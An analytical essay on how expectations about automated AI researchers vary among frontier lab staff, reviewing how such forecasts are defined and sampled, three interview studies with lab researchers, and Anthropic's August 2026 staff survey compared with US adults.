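# How AI timeline views are distributed among frontier lab staff

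## What is being measured and in whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. AI systems now write most of the code inside such companies, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies also want to automate AI research itself. An automated AI researcher would be an AI system that can do the work of a human researcher. Forecasters are very interested in when such a system will arrive, because it could help build its own successor.

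Frontier lab staff have a reputation for expecting automated researchers early. They use models that outsiders can't use, and many of them do research themselves, but they also chose to join the labs, and many hold stock in them. Any account of what they expect and how much they disagree depends on who counts as lab staff, what counts as a forecast, and how much an AI system must do to count as an automated researcher.

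### Who counts as lab staff

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study, restricts the term "frontier AI company" to the five firms above. This definition excludes every Chinese developer and puts two research scientists at other large technology companies into a separate "industry" group. A longer list would probably give a different distribution of timeline views. One interviewee, a professor from China, described Chinese AI companies as interested in applications and revenue, with little thought for runaway AI progress.

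The department people work in also matters. Meta employs tens of thousands of people, most of whom have nothing to do with training models, so "Meta staff" is too broad a population for this purpose. The younger labs are moving in the same direction. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 within the year, with most of the new hires in product development, engineering, research and sales. Anthropic also has sales and contracts staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) lists sales per representative and contracts processed among the things AI agents have sped up there. A contracts specialist at Anthropic may have a well-informed view of when AI will automate research, but lacks a researcher's direct experience of the work.

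*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of AI researchers, which excludes business, operations, marketing and legal staff, as well as people who build products on top of existing models. The choice of whom to include can change a survey's result by years. Suppose a third of a lab's employees are researchers who mostly say 2028, and everyone else mostly says 2032. A poll of the researchers would give a median of 2028, a poll of the whole company would give 2032, and a journalist could report either as the view of the lab's insiders.

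Former staff can speak more freely than current staff, but their knowledge of internal models becomes outdated within months, and some left because they disagreed with their colleagues. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current and four former lab researchers and rightly kept the two groups separate, because the former staff had more mixed views on how clear the path to automation is. Merging the groups would produce a sample of eleven "lab researchers", more than a third of whom no longer worked at a lab.

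Even the current staff of one company can change quickly. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). So at least four in five of the people who worked there that September had joined within the previous 21 months. If the median forecast at Anthropic shifted over that period, the cause could be people changing their minds or a change in who worked there.

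### Two kinds of spread

Most people name a year when asked to predict the arrival of automated AI researchers, but a year alone doesn't show how certain they are. Somebody who says "2030" might be nearly certain of it, or might think 2028 and 2045 are both quite possible. A full answer is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the milestone will have happened by each year. The median forecast is the year in which that chance reaches 50%.

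Public statements seldom come in this form. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). "Plausible" could mean 20% or 70%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues, summarizing what the lab leaders have said, write that Altman "expects" an automated AI researcher by 2028, which most readers would take to mean a probability above 50%. Chen (2026), in the original Engadget version of the Ammon News story, also describes March 2028 as a company goal. People set goals partly to make things happen, and a goal can be sensible with a one-in-three chance of success.

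When several people have given full distributions, we can separately measure how unsure each person is and how much they disagree with one another. For example, consider two hypothetical groups of eleven researchers. Everyone in group A gives identical answers, while group B has five people with early dates, five with late dates and one in between.

| Chance that the milestone has happened | by end of 2028 | by end of 2031 | by end of 2040 |
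|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, each of the eleven | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| Group B, each of the five early people | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Group B, the one in between | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| Group B, each of the five late people | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Group B, average of the eleven | 26% | 50% | 74% |

Both groups have a median forecast of 2031, and their average probabilities match in every column. But everyone in group A gives the same, very uncertain forecast, while most of group B falls into two camps that confidently disagree with each other. Telling the groups apart therefore requires the individual answers, not just the median or the averaged curve.

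If we pool everyone's distributions with equal weight, the variance of the pool equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. The first term measures uncertainty, and the second measures disagreement, which is zero for group A.

Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse. Suppose a pollster asks the two groups whether they expect the milestone by the end of 2030, and people say yes when they put the chance above half. Nobody in group A says yes, while five of the eleven people in group B do. If the pollster changes the date to the end of 2032, everyone in group A says yes, as do six of the eleven in group B. The change of year moves group A from 0% to 100%, even though its members agree completely. A figure such as "X% of staff expect this by 2030" is therefore only one point on a curve, and it shows little about how sure anyone is.

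Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI already outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Someone who gives a timeline while silently assuming no regulation, war or chip shortage is also making a conditional forecast.

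### Three milestones under one name

"Automated AI researcher" covers at least three different events. A person can consistently put them years apart.

The *most current tasks* milestone is reached when AI does the bulk of what a researcher does today. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) used a version of it when they surveyed Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap*. Their version was AI able to do at least 80% of the respondent's own current work by 2030, so a salesperson would be answering about sales rather than research.

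What counts as AI "doing" a task is also ambiguous. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Anthropic has applied the same scale to its own research and development. _Handoff at Frontier AI Companies_ (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but that Claude, the company's model, led only 26% of it in August 2026. Two Anthropic researchers who agree on the facts could therefore still disagree about whether AI already does most of their work.

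*Junior replacement* means that AI could take over a junior researcher's whole job without anyone redesigning it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest asking staff to what extent AI tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and they note that Anthropic has already asked its staff a similar question about one of its models. A system that could do 90% of a junior researcher's tasks still couldn't replace one if it couldn't notice when an instruction made no sense, remember what the team had already tried, or know whom to ask.

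OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", but by the company's own definition the system falls short of this bar, because a person still has to define its tasks. Ammon News quotes OpenAI as describing a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The standard may also change over time. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before. If labs come to hire only juniors who are good at what AI does badly, "replace a newly hired junior researcher" will be a harder test in 2028 than it was in 2025.

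In the *full cycle*, AI runs research from choosing the question to acting on the result, with no people involved. Pistillo and colleagues define it most strictly, as AI agents developing their own successors without human direction, execution, review or authorization. They divide the handover to AI into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and they judge decision-making the least advanced. Because their definition requires agents to have the authority as well as the ability, a date for the full cycle is partly a forecast about company policy and law. For example, a researcher might think AI will be able to run the cycle in 2029 but that no board will let it do so before 2040.

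People might expect years to pass between AI doing most research tasks and AI running the full cycle, and Amdahl's law gives one reason this gap matters. Suppose AI does 80% of a project instantly and people do the other 20% at their old pace. The project then takes a fifth of the time it used to, so research goes at most five times faster, however good the AI is. If AI does 95%, the limit is twenty times. This limit disappears only when people do none of the work, and even then computing power and slow training runs may impose others. Human involvement already slows work with AI. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that sessions with Claude consist of around 80% waiting for human input.

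Some writers distinguish between the milestones more carefully than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, but they commit much less firmly to full automation, saying only "possibly all of it". Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect the complete handover between 2027 and 2028, and one of the two sources they cite is a September 2026 post by OpenAI. But OpenAI's stated target for March 2028 is "an automated AI researcher", which doesn't rule out a human reviewing the work and signing off on it.

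If AI can run the full research cycle without people, it can also do most of researchers' current tasks and replace a junior researcher. So a person whose forecasts are consistent never gives the full cycle a higher probability by a given year than either of the other two milestones. Those two have no fixed order, because a system could replace a junior researcher and still be unable to do most of what a senior researcher does.

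### What a coherent insider view would look like

"Insiders think X" is a claim about a group, and it can fail in several ways. Four tests help to pin it down.

Staff should agree on dates, meaning that the differences between their median forecasts for one stated milestone should be small compared with each person's own uncertainty. Groups A and B in the table both report 2031, but only A meets this criterion.

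If lab staff share a picture of how AI will develop, they should agree on the order of steps. Field and colleagues distinguish three stages: AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of the research while people keep the overall direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. People can agree on this sequence and still differ by a decade on when it ends. Agreement on the sequence would be worth knowing about, but it is a much weaker finding than the usual claim about insiders.

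Staff should also differ from outsiders by more than they differ among themselves. If the lab median is 2030 and the outside median is 2034, but the middle half of lab staff ranges from 2028 to 2035, then knowing that someone works at a lab is little help in predicting their forecast. The result also depends heavily on which outsiders are chosen. Sacher and colleagues compare Anthropic staff with US adults, whereas Field and colleagues compare lab researchers with, among others, academic ones. A gap between lab staff and the public might come from technical knowledge that any AI professor shares, so a gap between lab staff and AI professors is better evidence that being inside a lab makes the difference, or at least that labs attract a certain sort of person.

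A pattern in timeline views should hold across companies. If it appears only at Anthropic, it describes Anthropic's staff rather than frontier lab staff in general. Small samples can't settle this, because seven current staff across five companies is only one or two people per company.

### The survey one would want

An ideal survey would start from a complete list of staff at each frontier lab, with their roles. Such lists exist, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that human-resources departments already keep headcounts by type of role. Outside researchers have no access to these records, so they rely instead on workshop programmes and personal referrals.

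The surveyors would draw a random sample from each list, sampling research staff and other departments separately. The sample needn't be huge, since 400 random answers give a percentage that is accurate to within about 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level. With 25 answers the margin is about 20 points, and with 7 it is about 37. Response rates matter at least as much as sample size. If 60% of the sample reply and half of those say yes, the true share in the full sample could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on what the other 40% think. A bigger sample wouldn't narrow that range.

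The wording would be fixed and the same at every company. Respondents would give a probability for each milestone by the end of, say, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2045, with an option for "never". For the full cycle, they would answer separately about what AI will be able to do and what companies will let it do. The tasks would come from a dated list rather than being described as "your current work", because the survey would run for years and people stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI takes it over.

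Answers would be anonymous, at least to the employer, but this is hard to achieve. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a staff questionnaire about AI use, opens with questions about the respondent's name, team, mix of research and engineering, and start date. An analyst would want nearly all of these details to separate researchers from engineers and newcomers from veterans. But team and start date together will often identify a person even without the name, and an employee who has just learned that the company is aiming for 2028 may not want to be on record as saying 2045. An outside body could hold the identities and publish only totals for groups above a certain size.

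Finally, someone would have to repeat the survey about every six months. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that staff surveys still lack a regular schedule, among other things, and expect falling response rates and survey fatigue to be the main difficulty. Because these companies grow so quickly, each round would need a fresh random sample to measure what staff think now, and a panel of earlier respondents to show whether anyone has changed their mind.

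## Interview studies with lab researchers

Three teams of outside researchers had no staff lists to sample from, so they found participants through publications, workshops and personal contacts. They interviewed them at length about using AI systems to automate AI research and engineering. Together, the teams reached at most 19 current or former employees of large AI companies. Only seven were definitely working at a frontier lab at the time.

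The three published question lists don't include requests for dates or probabilities, so the interviews can't be used to calculate a median forecast. They show what researchers think will be easy or hard for AI, and which disagreements lead them to predict early or late dates.

### Eight researchers on the next five years

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Epoch AI published it in August 2024, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute funded it. Three of the participants worked, or had recently worked, at large industry AI labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD.

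"Large industry AI lab" could include companies outside the usual five, and some of the three may already have left their jobs. Anywhere from zero to three of them could therefore be current frontier lab staff. Owen quotes participants by number without naming their employers, so we can't tell which forecasts came from inside a lab.

Each participant described a typical day's work and then discussed which of their tasks AI might automate in the next five years (until about 2029). Two expected extensive automation. They thought researchers would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an AI agent would write the code and run it. Judging by how these two spent their time, that would automate at least half of their work. Such an agent resembles the "research intern" that OpenAI has since announced.

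Two participants expected only modest help from AI. One of them thought it could raise productivity by 20 to 50% at most, and considered even that optimistic. The remaining four expected coding assistants to keep improving but thought AI would take over few tasks entirely.

Most of the eight stressed that they had low confidence and were describing only the most likely scenario. Someone who gave heavy automation by 2029 a 40% chance would therefore be in the same middle group as someone who gave it a 2% chance.

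All eight participants expected automation to come mainly through engineering, such as writing and debugging code. Their accounts of their working days help explain why. Six said planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but these seem to take little time compared with building and fixing experiments, so an AI system that codes well could save a researcher many hours without contributing any good research ideas. Participants also thought coding would be easier for AI than forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

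Four of the interviewed researchers named reliability as an obstacle. One of them pointed out that if an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Four named open-ended planning, such as an agent working out for itself how to raise a model's score from 75% to 80%. For each of these two obstacles, two of the four expected big improvements within five years. Two researchers named deep reasoning and two named novelty, and none of them predicted such improvements.

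### The sparse-attention and debugging tasks

Owen also wanted to know how good an agent would have to be to make a difference. He showed participants two test tasks then under development and asked how much of their time an agent would save if it could do such work alone.

The first task was a well-defined experiment. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of a text to the others, and comparing every pair takes a lot of computing power when the text is long. Sparse attention uses less by comparing only some of the pairs. The agent would receive a trained model and its code, replace the ordinary attention with a sparse version, train the model a little further and measure how well it performed.

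Five of the eight interviewees thought an agent that could do this kind of work would speed up AI research significantly. One of them had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention and estimated that such an agent would automate 60% of their time. The other three saw little benefit, and one of them estimated it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months.

The second task was to fix a bug in code for Nvidia chips that made simultaneous operations interfere with each other. Six of the eight interviewees expected significant acceleration from an agent with this skill. The main objection was that the bug was too easy, because it produced a clear error. Researchers can lose far more time when code runs without an error but gives wrong results.

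Overall, six of the eight thought that agents able to do one or both kinds of task would have a substantial effect on their work. But six of the eight also doubted that AI would reach this level soon, according to the shorter summary that Epoch AI published alongside the report, Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). These seem to be two different sets of six people, with four in common:

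- Two participants thought such agents would transform their work and would arrive within five years.
- Four thought such agents would transform their work but didn't expect them so soon.
- Two doubted that such agents would help much even if they did arrive.

The two pessimists' disagreement with the others isn't really about timing. One of them argued that when researchers do something new, writing the code themselves and keeping track of every decision is part of the research. A person with this view could accept the optimists' forecast of AI capabilities and still expect little effect on AI research. If an agent passed both tests next month, the middle four would have a reason to bring their forecasts forward, but the pessimists wouldn't.

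Owen concludes that the open question is when AI will automate engineering tasks, since everyone agrees these are the tasks that matter. That fits six of the participants well, but for the other two, the more important question is how much automated engineering would be worth.

### Speed after full automation

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes interviews with five current or past employees of leading AI companies. The interviews took place in March 2024, a year before publication.

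The interviewers asked the five interviewees to imagine that AI had already automated their whole company. Every employee would have 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so the company would have 900 times as much intellectual labor. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra to run the copies.

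The interviews are about how much faster AI would progress after research is fully automated, and what would limit that progress. Because the scenario assumes full automation, the answers contain no information about when it will happen. Someone who expects automated researchers in 2027 could give the same answers as someone who expects them in 2060.

The interviewers asked how long the company would need to make progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years, though not everyone kept to those periods. Dividing the normal time by the shortened time gives the speed-up.

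| Researcher | Progress that normally takes | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
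| 5 | 10 years | 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarizes these answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. The figure of 20 comes from one person, and Researcher 1's answer for three years is below 2.

Even a factor of 20 is small next to a 900-fold increase in labor. Most of the researchers said this was because experiments take time to run and need a lot of computing power. One said that experiments already wait for chips, so extra researchers would mostly make the queue longer. The five still thought AI staff could get more out of the same chips by avoiding bugs, planning experiments better and testing ideas on small models first. Small tests can mislead, though, because some techniques work only in large models.

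The researchers disagreed widely about how much a whole project would speed up if people and chips were allocated better. Researcher 5 estimated 5%, while Researcher 3 estimated 10 to 100 times, with a very wide range of possibilities.

The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4's answers imply that the first three years' worth of progress would come ten times faster than normal, and the next seven years' worth only about two to two and a half times faster. We would expect this pattern if AI staff quickly used up the easy improvements and then had to wait for more computing power. Researcher 1's answers imply the opposite, a slow start followed by faster progress.

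Views on speed affect timelines for anything that comes after automated research. Suppose two people agree that AI will automate AI research in 2030, and that AI far beyond human ability needs another ten years of progress at the normal rate. AI far beyond human ability would then arrive in 2034 or 2035 with Researcher 1's numbers, and in 2031 or 2032 with Researcher 5's.

The five participants may not have answered independently. At least one heard that others had named computing power as the bottleneck, and was glad because runaway progress through software alone "just sounds terrifying". If the interviewers made such remarks before asking for estimates, the remarks could have pulled the estimates closer together.

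The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks. Forethought warns that the sample is small and biased, and that it best represents researchers who expect relatively fast progress over the next decade. Transformer's news article *When AI starts writing itself* gives the same range of two to 20 as an estimate from "interviews with AI researchers", which probably means these five people, though few readers would guess that the number was so small.

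### How Field and colleagues chose and classified their participants

Field and colleagues interviewed more lab researchers than the other two teams did, and theirs is the only one of the three studies that separates current from former staff. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, or about one in seven. They don't give separate response rates for lab staff and academics.

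Of the 25 participants, seven came from a literature search for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", which refer to AI improving AI in a potentially runaway loop. Eight came from workshops and papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which earlier participants suggest others. Many of those contacts came from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training program for AI safety researchers.

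These routes favor people who are already interested in automating AI research. The interviewers partly made up for this by asking for the names of people who might disagree. That was a sensible way to hear a wider range of arguments, but because the sample was built to include dissenters, it can't show how common dissent is.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions, with room for follow-ups. One early question was about AI 2027, a published scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Raising it so early may have influenced what participants considered fast or slow.

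The researchers also defined the technology under discussion for participants as AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They kept the definition broad to avoid leading anyone, but it is easier to meet than any of the three milestones described earlier, and a good coding assistant arguably meets it. Two participants with the same expectations could therefore give different answers if one was thinking of AI that makes useful contributions and the other of AI that replaces a human researcher.

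The first author analyzed the transcripts by tagging recurring ideas and grouping the tags into themes. Nobody else repeated this work, so we don't know whether a second reader would have tagged the same passages. The paper shows a small sign of this problem, reporting in one place that all but one participant accept that AI could come to improve itself autonomously, and in another that two participants clearly dismiss the idea.

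For the charts, Field and colleagues instead gave Claude each anonymized transcript in a separate session and had it choose a category for the participant's view, with "unsure" as an option. They published one prompt, which includes the type of organization the participant worked for, and adapted similar ones for the other charts. A model that associates frontier labs with confidence about AI might put an ambiguous answer from a lab researcher under "clear path" and the same answer from a professor under "major obstacles". This would exaggerate the difference the charts are meant to measure, and leaving out the affiliation would have prevented it.

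### Clear path or major obstacles

The chart most relevant to timelines sorts participants by whether they saw a clear path to automating AI research or major obstacles. Most current lab researchers saw a clear path. Former lab researchers had mixed views, and academics' views were more spread out, with several seeing major obstacles. Participants from nonprofits and other companies mostly saw major obstacles.

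Field and colleagues describe these groups without giving a count for each. Field's later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected the current gains from scaling (training larger models on more data) to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Only seven current lab researchers took part, so at least five of the 12 worked elsewhere. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

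A researcher may also give an early date without seeing a clear path. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years. Most people would consider such a discovery important research.

Among the quoted lab researchers, Participant 1 came closest to giving a date. This person relied on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimates the length of software task, in hours of human work, that AI can complete half the time. Participant 1 assumed that this length doubles every four months and guessed that it would reach 40 hours, a normal working week, after five more doublings. That would take 20 months, until spring 2027. But a system that can complete week-long tasks half the time is still some way from an automated researcher,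 and the paper gives no date from Participant 1 for reaching that point.

The interviewers also asked what evidence would change participants' minds. Better AI coding came up most often, in eight interviews. Participants in five interviews mentioned demonstrations, such as an AI system training a model by itself, even unreliably. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see AI get better at judging research ideas, including in fields outside its training data. Such answers are useful because people who disagree about dates can agree in advance on what evidence should change their views. Field notes that AI has already passed some of the suggested milestones.

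### Disagreement among current lab researchers

The seven current lab researchers also disagreed with each other. Participant 1 expected that a model very good at coding would need only a little more work to become superhuman at machine-learning research, and thought "singularity" was a good word for what might follow. Participant 6 expected a gradual change, much like an increase in the supply of labor, and objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly begin.

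Participant 4 thought AI companies had more to gain from selling AI to other industries than from trying to automate everything themselves, because the companies know so little about those industries. This participant also thought automated AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Participant 3 saw no definite limit on self-improvement except perhaps data. Participant 7 said overcoming large obstacles would take a "quantum leap", but also expected tools that would let them work three to five times faster.

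Most of these doubts are about how dramatic automation will be rather than when it will come. Participant 6 could give an earlier date than Participant 1, because someone who thinks the process is gradual may also think it has already started. A poll that collected only a single year from each person would hide this difference.

Participants expressed skepticism about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews. Only 14 participants were outside the two lab groups, so at least two of the 16 were current or former lab researchers.

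### Why lab researchers and academics differ

Field groups participants' theories about the gap between labs and universities under selection, proximity and hype. The selection theory is that people who believe in the technology are more likely to leave academia for a lab.

Lab researchers have watched AI improve first-hand. Participant 10, a former lab researcher, recalled that people inside the labs had repeatedly seen arguments against further progress turn out to be false. This gives them reasonable grounds to expect more progress. But much of that record is now public, so it should also persuade academics, unless living through it is more persuasive than reading about it.

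Pressure from investors could explain why a chief executive would exaggerate in public, but it explains anonymous interviews less well, because a researcher gains little by exaggerating in them. Staff might still have come to believe their company's message after hearing it every day.

Academics face their own pressures. A professor said that skepticism is part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticize seem uninformed. A PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot, and Participant 7 suggested that academics worry about losing funding. If these accounts are right, some academics may expect automation earlier than they admit to colleagues.

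All the current lab researchers reported regular internal discussions of AI timelines, and Participant 6 said that leaders raise the topic and encourage staff to think about it. Many academics had given it little thought. Regular discussion probably makes lab researchers better informed, but it also spreads opinions, so their views provide less evidence than if they had reached them separately.

The former lab researchers offer a rough test of these theories, because they also chose to join a lab and saw its progress from the inside. If either were enough to make people confident, most former staff should see a clear path, as most current staff do. Their views are more mixed, which could mean that doubters are more likely to leave, or that confidence fades once people no longer see the newest models. With only four former researchers, the difference could also be due to chance.

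### Reasons and percentages

The main advantage of interviews is that the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. If a survey had asked Owen's participants whether AI would greatly speed up their work by 2029, six might have answered no. The survey wouldn't have shown that four of them doubted that capable agents would arrive, while two doubted that the agents would be useful.

Interviews can also reveal agreement between people who give different dates. Owen found that participants expected AI to take over engineering well before planning and interpretation. A year later, 15 of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed also distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often thought having the ideas would be harder for AI. Both optimists and skeptics made this distinction. Since it appears in two studies that asked different questions, it is probably common among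 AI researchers, at least those interested in the subject.

Computing power also came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, and most of the five people in the Forethought study considered it the main bottleneck. But some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

None of the studies can show what percentage of lab staff hold a given view. Even if the seven current lab researchers had been a random sample and had all seen a clear path, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of all lab researchers who see one would extend down to 59%. They were in fact volunteers whom the interviewers found through the routes described above, so the uncertainty is larger, by an amount no standard formula can calculate.

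Participants often said that their colleagues thought as they did. These reports may not reveal much about other staff, because researchers know best the views of those they talk to most, who may well be the ones who agree with them. Journalists rely on similar conversations. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, many frontier lab staff believe that AI will soon automate their jobs, but their expectations "vary wildly as to when", and some thought the end of 2026 was plausible. This fits the interviews, but without a count, readers can't tell how many people "some" refers to.

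## Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its employees about the future of AI, and 1,334 of them answered. The poll appears to be the largest published survey of staff at a single frontier lab. Unlike the interviews with lab researchers, it produced percentages.

Sacher and colleagues published the results that October, alongside the answers 10,980 US adults gave to mostly the same questions. They wanted to know why people disagree so much about AI's effect on the economy, and in particular whether the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do or about how quickly businesses will adopt it. The main findings are therefore about work and science in general, so readers have to infer any forecast for AI research from them.

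### Who answered and what Anthropic asked

The staff poll was open from 9 to 12 August, and people from every department took part, according to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report and its appendix. Anthropic didn't weight the answers, so if engineers were more likely to reply than salespeople, the results lean towards engineers' views.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed US adults between 11 and 23 August through an opt-in online panel. It weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income. The sample leaves out people who don't use the internet, and Sacher and colleagues accept that weighting may not remove every difference between people who join such panels and those who don't.

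The questions covered capabilities, adoption, how independently AI will work, how much time it saves, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. For capabilities, respondents considered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They judged when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it that way. This wording was a good choice because many forecasts of automated research don't separate what AI can do from what companies will let it do.

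The two surveys gave unsure respondents different options. US adults could choose "don't know", and Park reports that 12 to 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those people out when they calculated the percentages. Staff had no "don't know" option, so unsure employees could only skip the question or pick a side. The published figure for US adults who expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is 39%. If 12 to 21% answered "don't know" to that question, the figure is 31 to 34% of everyone who saw it.

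### What staff and the public expect

| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI able to do at least 80% of the respondent's current work by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of the respondent's work hours that AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

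Staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do today and disagreed mostly about how fast it will improve. If the difference were just that staff knew more about current models, we would expect the two groups to disagree about the present too. However, staff could have answered about released models while basing their forecasts on newer ones.

One source of the gap may be how much time AI saves staff, shown in the last row of the table. More than twice as many staff as other AI users report that AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees who see this every day have reason to expect much more by 2030. But they also have unusual jobs, and many do the kind of computer work that AI handles best.

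Staff and the public seem to reason similarly about AI's effect on jobs. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link to be about equally strong. They conclude that the groups have had different experiences of AI's capabilities, and probably don't hold different views of how the labor market works. That is plausible, but it leaves out the possibility that people with high expectations of AI were more likely to join Anthropic.

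Comparing Anthropic's staff with people who use its models but work elsewhere would help to separate these explanations. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users. Around 4% thought Claude could already do their entire job, which is close to the 5% of US workers who expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of theirs by 2030. So high expectations also occur among Anthropic's customers, who chose to use the product just as employees chose to join the company.

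The headline about half of users is probably too strong, though. The Decoder reports that 33% of users said AI can handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said all of them. Those groups add up to 51%, but the first includes people who answered 30 or 40%, so the share who said "half or more" could be as low as 18%.

Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for US adults. These figures are the model's results, not people's own predictions of economic growth. An employee might expect AI to be able to do 80% of their work and still find 17% growth absurd. According to Park, beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap between the two medians, so the gap only partly reflects disagreement about when AI will reach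 a given level.

Public opinion also moved within weeks. Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 US adults between 17 and 24 September, and the share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Chance is unlikely to explain a five-point rise in samples this large. The median growth figure barely changed, at 5.6%. Staff opinion could well be just as changeable, in which case the 91% figure is reliable only for the week in August when it was collected.

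### The spread behind the average

The report's key findings include no measure of how widely staff answers varied and no split by department. The average of 75% and the "over half" who answered 80% or more do limit the possibilities, but not by much. Here are two hypothetical sets of answers that fit both figures:

- 60% of respondents say AI could do 80% of their work, and the other 40% say 67.5%.
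- 60% of respondents say 95%, and the other 40% say 45%.

In the first case, staff nearly agree. In the second, most of them expect AI to be able to do almost their whole job, while a large minority expect it to do less than half. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 6 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second. The standard deviation could be anywhere from 5 to 43 points across all the sets of answers that fit the two published figures.

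The average rules out a large group of extreme skeptics among the respondents, since at most a third can have answered 25% or less. If more had, the average would have been below 75% even if everyone else had answered 100%.

Splitting the results by department would be more useful than weighting them. Suppose technical staff average 85%, everyone else averages 65%, and each group makes up half of the respondents, so the overall average is 75%. If technical staff are only a third of the company, the correct average is about 72%, and weighting changes the result by just three points. Neither average shows the 20-point difference between technical staff and everyone else.

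Even that difference would be hard to interpret, because programmers and salespeople would be describing different jobs. A programmer could give a higher number than a salesperson while holding the same view of AI. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't have this problem, since everyone is judging the same event. If Anthropic published only one result by department, the result for that question would be the best choice.

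### Eighty percent of current work and an automated researcher

Many of the respondents don't do research, so the result about 80% of current work is not a direct forecast of automated AI researchers. A salesperson might answer 30% because customers insist on dealing with a person, but still expect AI to run the whole research cycle by 2028.

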